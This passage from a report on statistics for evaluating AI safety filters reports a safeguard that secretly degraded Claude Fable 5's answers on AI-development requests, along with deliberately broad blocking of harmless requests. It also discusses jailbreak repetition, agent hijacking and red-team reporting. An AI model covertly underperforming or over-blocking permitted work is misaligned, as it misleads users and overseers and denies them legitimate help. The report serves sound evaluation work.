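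With this much overlap between the filters' misses, about 610 unsafe replies give 80% power, compared with 1,350 per filter if each is tested on a separate sample. The number would fall to about 260 if the new filter caught everything the established one did. If the misses were unrelated, the evaluator would still need about 1,350 replies, but could use the same set for both filters.

Readers can also apply McNemar's test to published results that give only totals. In the writing-style test, misses rose from 6 to 18 for the HarmBench classifier and from 1 to 6 for WildGuard. Readers don't know how many replies each judge missed in both versions, but they can calculate the p-value (the chance of a split at least this uneven if style made no difference) for every possible number. For the HarmBench classifier, the p-value is at most 2.3%. For WildGuard it is at least 6%, so its rise could plausibly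 be chance.

When a filter is tested on saved replies, outcomes can change only from unsafe to safe. McNemar's test needs at least six such changes to reach significance, and about 790 saved replies would give an 80% chance of that when the unsafe rate falls from 2% to 1%. But a single correctly labelled unsafe reply that the filter blocks proves that it prevents some unsafe output, so the more useful question is how much it prevents. In the earlier example, where a filter blocked 28 of 40 unsafe replies, the Wilson interval for the reduction is 55% to 82%.

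### Related prompts

All these formulas assume independent examples. Prompts often come in families, such as paraphrases, translations or one request in many disguises, and a filter that misses one member is more likely to miss the others. With families of average size m and a correlation ρ between results in the same family, the evaluator needs more examples by a factor of roughly:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

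Statisticians call this the design effect. For families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, it is 1.9, so the required sample rises from 384 unsafe replies to about 730.

The correction can be large even when the correlation is small. In their main test of Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues used 5,681 attack attempts, all derived from ten dangerous questions. These would be equivalent to about 850 independent attempts at a correlation of 0.01, and about 100 at 0.1. The drop in attack success was too large for the smaller effective sample to matter much, but any claim about other dangerous questions is based on only ten questions.

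*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much related questions increase the standard error on real benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times larger after accounting for questions that shared a passage, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages, the standard error was 1.9 times larger. Translated test sets for filters would probably show a similar increase.

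When examples come in families, evaluators can calculate clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within each family. They can also use a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to measure how much the result varies. The bootstrap has to resample whole families, as *ShallowDefend* does for its overall safety average.

### Repeated replies to the same prompt

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a base model answers the same request differently. The study collected 20 replies to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four small models, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply's label matched the majority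 label only 92.5% of the time.

Larsen concludes that tests need more than one reply per prompt. This is true for claims about particular prompts, but one reply per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate of unsafe output. The majority label, meaning the label that most replies to a prompt receive, is also a poor measure of safety. If a prompt draws an unsafe reply 3 times out of 20, its majority label is safe, but 15% of the users who send it will get an unsafe reply.

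Miller's formula for the variance (the square of the standard error) helps to decide between more prompts and more repeats. With n prompts and K replies to each, it is:

(variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

For a fixed total of n × K replies, using new prompts reduces the variance at least as much as repeating the same ones. Repeats are worthwhile when good prompts are scarce. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference between two models from about 13 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, on a real coding benchmark with 164 questions, comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated answers cut the detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

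Lowering the temperature makes replies more consistent but, as Miller warns, it also changes the behaviour under test. In Larsen's data, Llama changed its label between seeds on 5% of prompts at a temperature of 0 and on 24% at a temperature of 1. A filter evaluation should use the product's own temperature.

Repeated replies to the same prompt also need careful counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful replies on 4 of 328 prompts after the model answered each prompt five times. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with harmful replies is 0.3% to 3.1%. The card did not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience.

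### Many comparisons

A test with a 5% false alarm rate will sometimes find a difference that isn't there, and running more tests makes this more likely. If a developer tests a useless filter change separately in 14 independent harm categories, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 51%.

Holm's method corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the evaluator declares significant, so it suits a first search for weak categories better than a published safety claim.

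The rule of three needs a similar adjustment. If a filter has no failures in n trials in each of 14 categories, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate for any one category chosen in advance. For all 14 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to be about 5.6/n.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that runs these corrections along with Wilson intervals, McNemar's test, clustered bootstraps and power calculations. To demonstrate it, Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were no longer significant. Chandrahas had only total scores and had to treat the models as separate samples, so a paired test on the individual answers might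 well have found some of these gaps significant.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the developer made, including those that used thresholds, filter versions or test sets left out of the paper.

### Three accounts of the error bar

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions. He then derives the uncertainty from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. In his worked power calculation, a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, and he advises that new tests have at least 1,000.

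Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using normal approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small datasets with known true rates. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals calculated by treating every rate as equally likely at first and then updating on the data.

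The two papers can apply to the same benchmark, although they seem to be about tests of different sizes. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal approximations for thousands of questions, but they also argue that evaluators should analyse the subtasks of a large benchmark separately, which often leaves a small sample for each subtask. A filter's results, for example, can be split by harm category.

For filters, the problem is worse than the 92.5% suggests, because the simulation drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, while rates of unsafe output are usually near zero. With a true rate of 1% and 100 replies, 37% of samples contain no unsafe reply. The normal interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The same happens with a true rate of 0.1% and 1,000 replies, so "a few hundred" is not a safe minimum. The count of the rarer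 outcome matters more than the total number of replies. Bootstrapping doesn't help, since *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that ordinary bootstrap intervals also collapse to zero when every observed value is zero. For 0 failures in 300, the Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals all end at 1.2% or 1.3%, so the choice among them hardly matters.

The papers disagree more sharply about how to handle test questions that are related to each other. Miller recommends clustered standard errors. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on these were also too narrow for small datasets, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each prompt family gave reliable intervals. Miller's simpler method is therefore reasonable for an evaluation with hundreds of prompt families, but not for one with ten.

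In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a third account, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Miller's framework assumes the target is generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues accept either, provided the evaluator states which. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, where the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

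Keller and colleagues also favour a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model. They tested it on 22 models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, it often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but needs more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question, which helps an evaluator decide whether to add more prompts or more repeats of each prompt. The method probably adds little for a single filter with one result per reply. It is more useful when many filters have checked the same items.

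The distinction between the two targets is useful even without the model. If a filter always gives the same reply the same score, its recall on a fixed set of labelled replies has no sampling error. That recall is enough for an operator who wants to know whether an update still blocks 200 particular replies. A claim that the filter catches 90% of unsafe outputs extends to replies outside that set, so it needs the wider interval.

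Even that interval applies only to replies like those in the test. Mo and colleagues, for example, found an F1 on unfamiliar sources far below any interval calculated from the familiar ones. Testing more replies also doesn't remove the judge's errors, which need a separate correction. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied a chatbot benchmark where judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, and found that no number of questions could make a single judge's results meet the conventional standard of reliability, because the judges disagreed about which systems were better.

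## Tests by people trying to defeat the filter

Someone determined to get an unsafe reply will drop the prompts that fail and repeat the ones that work, and may need to succeed only once. Suppose a filter blocks 980 of the 1,000 attack prompts in a published set, and the 20 that get through all rely on the same trick. The attack success rate is 2%, but a person who knows the trick gets an unsafe reply nearly every time. The rate depends on how many examples of each kind of attack happen to be in the set, while misusers will mostly use the kind that works.

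Defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers could adapt to them, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading AI systems, which often combine filters with safety training. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported that by December 2025 it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

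A fixed test can show a much lower attack success rate than one in which testers adapt their attacks to the system. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports on attacks that hijack agents into carrying out a stranger's instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. The best attack that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. The experiment tested a model rather than a filter, so the gap may be a different size for filters, but an attacker can study a filter's weaknesses in the same way.

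### What a report of adversarial testing must state

| Fact to report | Why the result depends on it |
|---|---|
| Who the testers were | Experts may quickly find a weakness that novices would miss |
| What they knew and could access | Testers who know how the filter works waste fewer tries |
| How long they worked | A filter that holds for an hour may fail within a day |
| Whether they could adapt to the filter | Replaying old attacks does not show what a person would do after a block |
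| How many tries counted as one attempt | More tries give more chances to succeed |
| Who judged success, and by what criterion | Different judges give different rates for identical replies |

Working time can be the most informative of these. UK AISI compared two systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of harmful requests, for each. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later one took over seven hours and required a new attack. If UK AISI had reported only whether its testers succeeded, the two systems would have looked equally weak.

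Readers also need to know which version the testers attacked. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version. A model may also have different safeguards on different platforms, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major way of offering the model.

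Even the testers' written instructions affect the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found 13 ways in which the instructions differed. Time limits, for example, ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then gave 45 versions of the instructions to an automated attacker and used the resulting 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined it. The attacker was a language model, and people may respond to instructions differently. Feffer and colleagues call results reported without the instructions "uninterpretable", which is fair for a success rate but too strong for a single successful attack that others can replay.

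### How repetition changes the rate

Suppose a filter stops 98% of tries. The chance that it stops all of 50 independent tries is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so at least one gets through about 64% of the time. For the same filter and attack, one paper could report an attack success rate of 2%, the share of tries that succeed, while another could report 64%, the share of requests on which at least one of 50 tries succeeds.

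The formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ for K tries with a success chance of p each, assumes that every request is equally hard. If only one request in ten can ever get through, with a 20% chance on each try, the average is still 2% per try, but the rate after 50 tries is only 10%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by modeling the success chance as a distribution across requests instead of a single value. In CAISI's test, average success on five hijacking tasks rose from 57% on one try to 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance on each try and the tries were independent, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

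Repeating a request can be enough to defeat a model that seems safe on one try. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, with no filter. A language model judging the replies found no successes with one try per request, but with 100 tries it found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these may be false alarms, because more tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one reply in a set of 100 safe ones.

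Changing the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of attack methods. On another model, one method led a second by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after Nguyen and colleagues changed how many replies each method could draw and how one of the methods searched. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the numbers of tries before the test and reporting success per try as well as cumulative success. Otherwise, a developer could wait for the results and publish only those for whichever number of tries looked best.

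### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with clinical trials. Suppose 65% of trial patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. To claim that the new treatment is better, the researchers have to generalise from these patients to others, and three-year survival has to be a reasonable measure of "better". Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would not be valid, however many patients took part.

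Comparisons of attacks often have this flaw. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack could pick the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the older one got a single reply. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try would give a success rate of 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2 160 plain questions 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting, and got at least one "success" on 83% of them. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on that model. The two figures came from different judges, so they are not strictly comparable, but much of the published attack's apparent strength may have come from repetition.

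To make clear what a rate is supposed to estimate, the paper defines a *probabilistic threat model* with three parts:

- The success criterion specifies which replies count as undesirable, as a perfect judge would apply it.
- The goal distribution specifies which harmful requests attackers make, and how often.
- The conditions specify the attackers' resources, information and limits.

These, together with a rule for combining tries, such as "any of 50", define the estimand, the probability that an attacker achieves a goal drawn from the distribution. Two measured rates support a comparison if they meet two conditions, and a larger sample can't make up for failing either one. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two estimands are meaningful to compare, unlike two-year and three-year survival. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures its estimand.

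### A claim that a filter halves attack success

A developer might announce that its filter halves attack success because testers succeeded on 40% of requests without it and 20% with it. For that comparison to be valid, the testers need the same goals, skills, time and number of tries in both conditions, and they must be free to adapt their attacks in both. If they wrote their attacks against the unfiltered system and the developer merely replayed them with the filter on, the 20% is the success rate of attackers who don't try to get around the filter. The comparison would then provide little evidence about determined misusers.

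Even with a fair comparison, the claim that a filter "halves" attackers' success is true only for a particular number of tries. The table assumes independent tries, equally hard requests, and a filter that cuts the success rate per try from 2% to 1%.

| Tries per request | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 48% |
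| 50 | 64% | 39% | 38% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | 12% |

On average, the filter doubles the number of tries an attacker needs, from 50 to 100. That is a minor nuisance if attackers can keep trying without penalty, but it could matter a great deal if each try risks a ban.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment. On a fixed set of 300 requests, a combination of input and output defences cut attack success from 34.0% to 9.7%, a relative reduction of 71%. When an adaptive attacker had ten tries per request, the defences cut success from 74.3% to 45.0%, a relative reduction of 39%. According to the paper, the fixed set overstates the protection roughly threefold, but this depends on the measure, because the defences cut success by more percentage points in the adaptive test (29) than on the fixed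 set (24).

Most of the rise in attack success seems to have come from the extra tries. With the defences on, an attacker that never saw the replies succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled requests, and one that read them and adapted succeeded on 48. The difference was not statistically significant, though a sample of 100 could easily miss a real advantage of that size.

Measurement validity requires requests that misusers would make and that the model can't answer without breaking the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of "harmful" prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of its ten prompts on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. In the 40% and 20% example, suppose that 10 percentage points of each rate came from harmless requests that the filter rightly let through. The true fall would be from 30% to 10%,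 so the filter would have done better than the developer claimed. The judge's error rates also matter, and they can easily differ between filtered and unfiltered replies.

### UK AISI's five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a process for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage rule against malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also name the kinds of attacker it has in mind and any assumptions.
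2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some, such as filters, stop users from getting harmful output. Others keep misusers off the system altogether or keep the existing safeguards effective over time.
3. Document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red teaming, fixed datasets and automated attacks, and outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
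5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. UK AISI suggests sharing this justification with outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

Under this process, a score on a fixed set is one piece of evidence in step 3. The process doesn't specify how good a result has to be. In May 2025, UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addressed that question and introduced an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

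### From testers' hours to a decision

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure safeguards by how long it takes to get around them. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester tries to get useful answers to these requests, which gives a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer adds time for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and combines the testers' curves.

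An *uplift model* converts this time into risk. If a novice needs r answers and could get Q a day from an unprotected assistant, the work takes r / Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days of evasion, so the novice needs r / Q + E(r) days for the same chance of success. Fewer people will persist that long. To estimate the yearly risk, the model multiplies the expected number of attempts a year by their average chance of success and by the damage each success would do. The assistant's uplift is this risk minus the risk if nobody had the assistant.

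Suppose 20 people a year make a serious attempt, each needs 300 answers at 10 a day, and 10% of those who get all 300 succeed. The figures for persistence are also invented.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | 0.1 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Safeguards that add 60 days | 90 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
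| A new jailbreak cuts this to 10 days | 40 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the developer had set a limit of 0.2 on the uplift, it could release the assistant with safeguards but would have to act when the new jailbreak appeared. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer commits to testing before and after release, and to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of a forecast that risk will exceed the limit. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards failed completely, so responding within a month was fast enough.

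The argument depends heavily on the testers. They have to be more skilled than the novices and at least as well resourced, and the developer has to pay them well for getting through the filter. They should not own shares in the company, because shares would give them a reason to fail. The developer also must not train its safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through the patching process it uses in the live product.

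A universal jailbreak is a particular problem because an attacker has to do most of the work only once. The seven hours that UK AISI's expert needed would add less than a day to an attempt, which Clymer and colleagues define as lasting more than two weeks. By this measure, a filter that resists an expert for seven hours might hardly reduce the risk. UK AISI expects novices to take far longer, but they could copy a published jailbreak. The risk therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices and patches jailbreaks.

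Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model whose parameters are highly uncertain. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or happen too fast for the developer to respond. The model's main advantage is that a reviewer can dispute a specific number, such as how many people would persist for 90 days, and see whether the decision changes.

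### Cost and reproducibility

A common objection is that these tests cost too much and that nobody can repeat them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that manual red teaming takes skilled people and a lot of time, and that its results can be inconsistent. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that many companies test privately and publish only terse summaries. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get little time, information or access to the model.

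One option is to automate the attacks, which lets evaluators run the same procedure on every version of a filter but can require a lot of computing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports over 700,000 GPU hours spent searching for universal jailbreaks, or one GPU running for 80 years. Simulations by Feffer and colleagues show that an automated attacker's results also depend on the instructions people write for it.

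Public competitions spread the work over many people and test every system under the same rules. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one with over 400 participants and more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. Participants found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models, but some models were much more resistant than others. Standard reporting would help with smaller tests too, and UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers developers a template.

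The objection about reproducibility is much stronger when testers find no attack than when they find one. If testers get past a filter, the developer or an auditor can replay the attack and check the reply, even if another team would never have found it. If testers find nothing, the filter may be strong, or they may have lacked time or skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a lack of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low. To interpret a null result, readers therefore need to know who tried, for how long and with what access. After a developer patches a weakness, replaying the old attack shows only that this attack no longer works. Testers have to search again to learn whether a slightly different attack works.

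## Evidence from filters in daily use

Red teaming shows what a determined attacker can get past a filter, but not how often ordinary users receive an unsafe reply or have a harmless one blocked, which depends on what they ask from day to day. Operators can measure these rates by recording what the filter would block without blocking it, switching the filter off for some users, auditing samples of replies, or comparing the periods before and after a change.

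There is little agreement on how to monitor deployed AI systems well. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the difficulties for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They describe six kinds of monitoring, which check whether a system works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, withstands attack, follows the law and benefits society at large. Practitioners reported missing standards, high costs, unclear baselines and correct labels that arrive late or never. One called the recording of uncertainty "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The report lists problems, so operators still have to work out for themselves how many replies to audit.

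### Running the filter silently

In a silent run, or shadow deployment, the filter scores every live reply, and the system logs the score but still sends the reply to the user. The operator counts the replies that the filter would have blocked and has people label a sample of them to estimate the filter's precision at the product's real prevalence of harmful replies. The operator can also use the logged scores to calculate the flag rate at other thresholds before choosing one.

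A silent run, in which the new filter flags replies without blocking them, leaves users no worse off than before if the product had no filter or the old one keeps running. It is indefensible for a new model that would be too dangerous to release unfiltered, because every unsafe reply the filter flags still reaches a user. A silent run also can't show how people respond to a block, and it doesn't test the code that does the blocking. That code needs testing because Cunningham and colleagues found, while developing Constitutional Classifiers++, that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks.

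A January 2026 paper reports a silent run on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A linear probe, a classifier that reads the base model's internal activations and uses very little compute, checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The combined score flagged 0.05% of traffic.

Even if every one of those flags was wrong, the system would have wrongly blocked only 0.05% of traffic, so the figure is good evidence that the filter rarely disrupts legitimate use. It doesn't measure recall, because a filter that never flagged anything would wrongly block 0% of traffic while missing every unsafe exchange. The paper includes no labels for the flagged exchanges and no estimate of how many unsafe ones the system missed in live traffic.

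Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original classifiers, which would be a fall of 87%. But they also give refusal rates from the first week on live traffic for four systems, including their own version of the older design.

| System | Refusal rate, live traffic | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
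| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

On these figures, the refusal rate fell by about a third from the older design to the final system, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Even this comparison is rough, because the systems presumably went live in different weeks and guarded different models.

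The evidence on what the final system catches comes from red teaming. The table counts attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The final system had the lowest rate, 0.005 per thousand queries compared with 0.019 for the older design, but its rate is based on only one such attack in 198,000 queries. Even if the queries were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would reach 0.028 per thousand, so the difference between those two systems could be due to chance.

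### Switching the filter off for some users

A randomised experiment gives the most direct evidence of what a filter does in a product. The operator picks a low-risk category of violation, such as mild profanity, and turns off blocking in that category for a small random share of users. The filter still scores the replies these users receive. People then label samples of delivered replies from both groups without knowing which group each reply came from, and the operator compares the number of unsafe replies per user.

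The log of blocked replies records what the filter removes on a first try, and the experiment also measures what users do next. In the running example, the filter blocks 4,500 of 5,000 unsafe replies, a 90% reduction. If 1,500 of the blocked users rephrased their requests and then got an unsafe reply, 2,000 unsafe replies would reach users and the reduction would be 60%. Each user has to be assigned to one group for the whole experiment, because otherwise a blocked user's second try could land in the group without the filter.

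The ethical problem is that the operator knowingly delivers replies it could have stopped, usually to people who don't know they are in an experiment. That is tolerable for swearing, but not for encouragement of self-harm or help with weapons. Help with weapons also mostly endangers people outside the experiment, who can't consent to it. In both of those categories, the operator can compare two filters, so that everyone keeps some protection. For milder violations, it can randomise only the replies that score just above the threshold, where blocking may well do as much harm as good. Either design needs a rule, set in advance, for stopping early if one group fares badly.

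*SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies in a neighbouring field, account moderation, at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. An older system froze accounts that it flagged as risky. For a random group of users, a new model reviewed those decisions and released the accounts it rated harmless with high confidence. Everyone else in the experiment stayed under the old policy. Weekly activity was higher in the group with the new model, by a relative margin between the high single digits and the low double digits in percentage terms.

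Wu and colleagues conclude that the model recovered valuable users whom the old system had frozen by mistake. The random split is sound, but higher activity doesn't support that conclusion. Freezing presumably stops or limits activity, so releasing accounts at random, or only fraudsters, would probably have raised it too. Later violations by the released accounts would have been a better outcome to compare.

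The paper also reports about 70% fewer wrong penalties. For compliance reasons, it withholds absolute volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals, and gives only orders of magnitude for the traffic affected. Readers therefore can't tell how precise the 70% is, or how many risky accounts the new model released to achieve it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They present the deployment as supporting evidence that the system works in production and base their quantitative claims on offline tests.

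### Auditing blocked and delivered replies

An operator can audit a filter without running an experiment, leaving it on for all users. The operator draws one random sample from the blocked replies and another from the delivered ones, mixes them, and has people label them without knowing which were blocked. The blocked sample gives the filter's precision, and the delivered sample gives the rate of unsafe replies that users still receive. Scaling both results up to the full traffic gives an estimate of recall.

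Most of the uncertainty comes from the sample of delivered replies. Suppose people label 2,000 delivered replies and find 1 that is unsafe. The best estimate of the unsafe rate is 0.05%, but the exact 95% interval runs from roughly 0.001% to 0.28%. If the true rate were 0.28%, a sample of 2,000 would still have a 2.5% chance of containing no more than one unsafe reply. If it were 0.001%, the chance of finding at least one would be about the same.

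In the running example, the operator delivers 985,550 replies a month, so the interval runs from about 12 unsafe replies to about 2,700. If the filter also blocked 4,500 unsafe replies that month, its recall could be anywhere from 62% to 99.7%. If the operator labeled ten times as many replies and found 10 unsafe ones, the range would narrow to between 83% and 95%. Enriched sampling can narrow the range with fewer labels.

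An operator could truthfully summarise the smaller audit as "99.95% of delivered replies were safe", though 99.5% would have been safe with no filter.

Audits also require someone to keep and read private conversations. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to require that all traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, partly to find attacks and partly to identify false positives. OpenAI limits some of its analyses to ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve models. This respects users' choices but excludes everyone else, and people who discuss sensitive matters may be more likely to opt out.

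### Comparing before and after

The simplest design compares the weeks before a filter change with the weeks after. It needs no control group, but the result includes the effect of everything else that changed. A new base model, a price cut, a school holiday or a widely shared jailbreak can all affect violation counts. If the operator also rewrote the policy, some replies that counted as violations before the change may be permitted after it.

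Running the old filter on the new traffic, without letting it block anything, removes much of this problem because both versions then assess the same replies. Tracking a category that the change should not have affected also helps. If an update was meant to reduce biology blocks but harassment blocks fell just as sharply, the update is probably not the main cause of the decline.

### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

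Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 while the product was live, and the case is well documented. The classifiers check requests as well as output, so the published figures don't isolate the effect of filtering output. When a classifier flagged a request or response in Anthropic's apps, the user got an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback. Developers using the model through its programming interface got a refusal by default.

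Anthropic made the classifiers broad on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

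Over the summer the company published several rates, and hardly any two of them share a denominator.

| Published figure | What it counts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions in which the safeguards fired | June |
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected by a restriction on AI development work | June |
| Over 99% | Uses of one reported bypass that a new classifier blocked | June |
| Almost all | Biology queries blocked at launch | August |
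| About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks | August |
| Roughly 60% fewer, for some users | Cybersecurity interventions per session | September |

The share of sessions with a block doesn't show what share of requests was blocked, because an affected session can contain one block or many. If every session had 20 requests, blocks in 5% of sessions could mean that the classifiers stopped anywhere from 0.25% of requests (one in each affected session) to 5% (all of them). The average also doesn't show which users were affected most, such as biology students.

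Counting fallbacks can also understate their effect. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the apps now stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so one trigger can affect many later replies. The user may not have typed the trigger, because the classifiers also check files, search results and memory.

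#### The hidden restriction

One safeguard initially made Fable 5's answers deliberately less effective, without notice to the user, when a request concerned frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers protested within hours of the release. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the safeguard "appalling". The company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, Anthropic (2026) had revised the system card to describe an ordinary fallback with a notice.

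Hidden interventions make the evidence on a filter unreliable. Users can't report a wrong block they never noticed, and outside testers can't separate the filter's effect from the model's ability. Visible fallbacks to another model also caused some trouble for testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered.

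#### What complaints can show

People complained about the visible safeguards too. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

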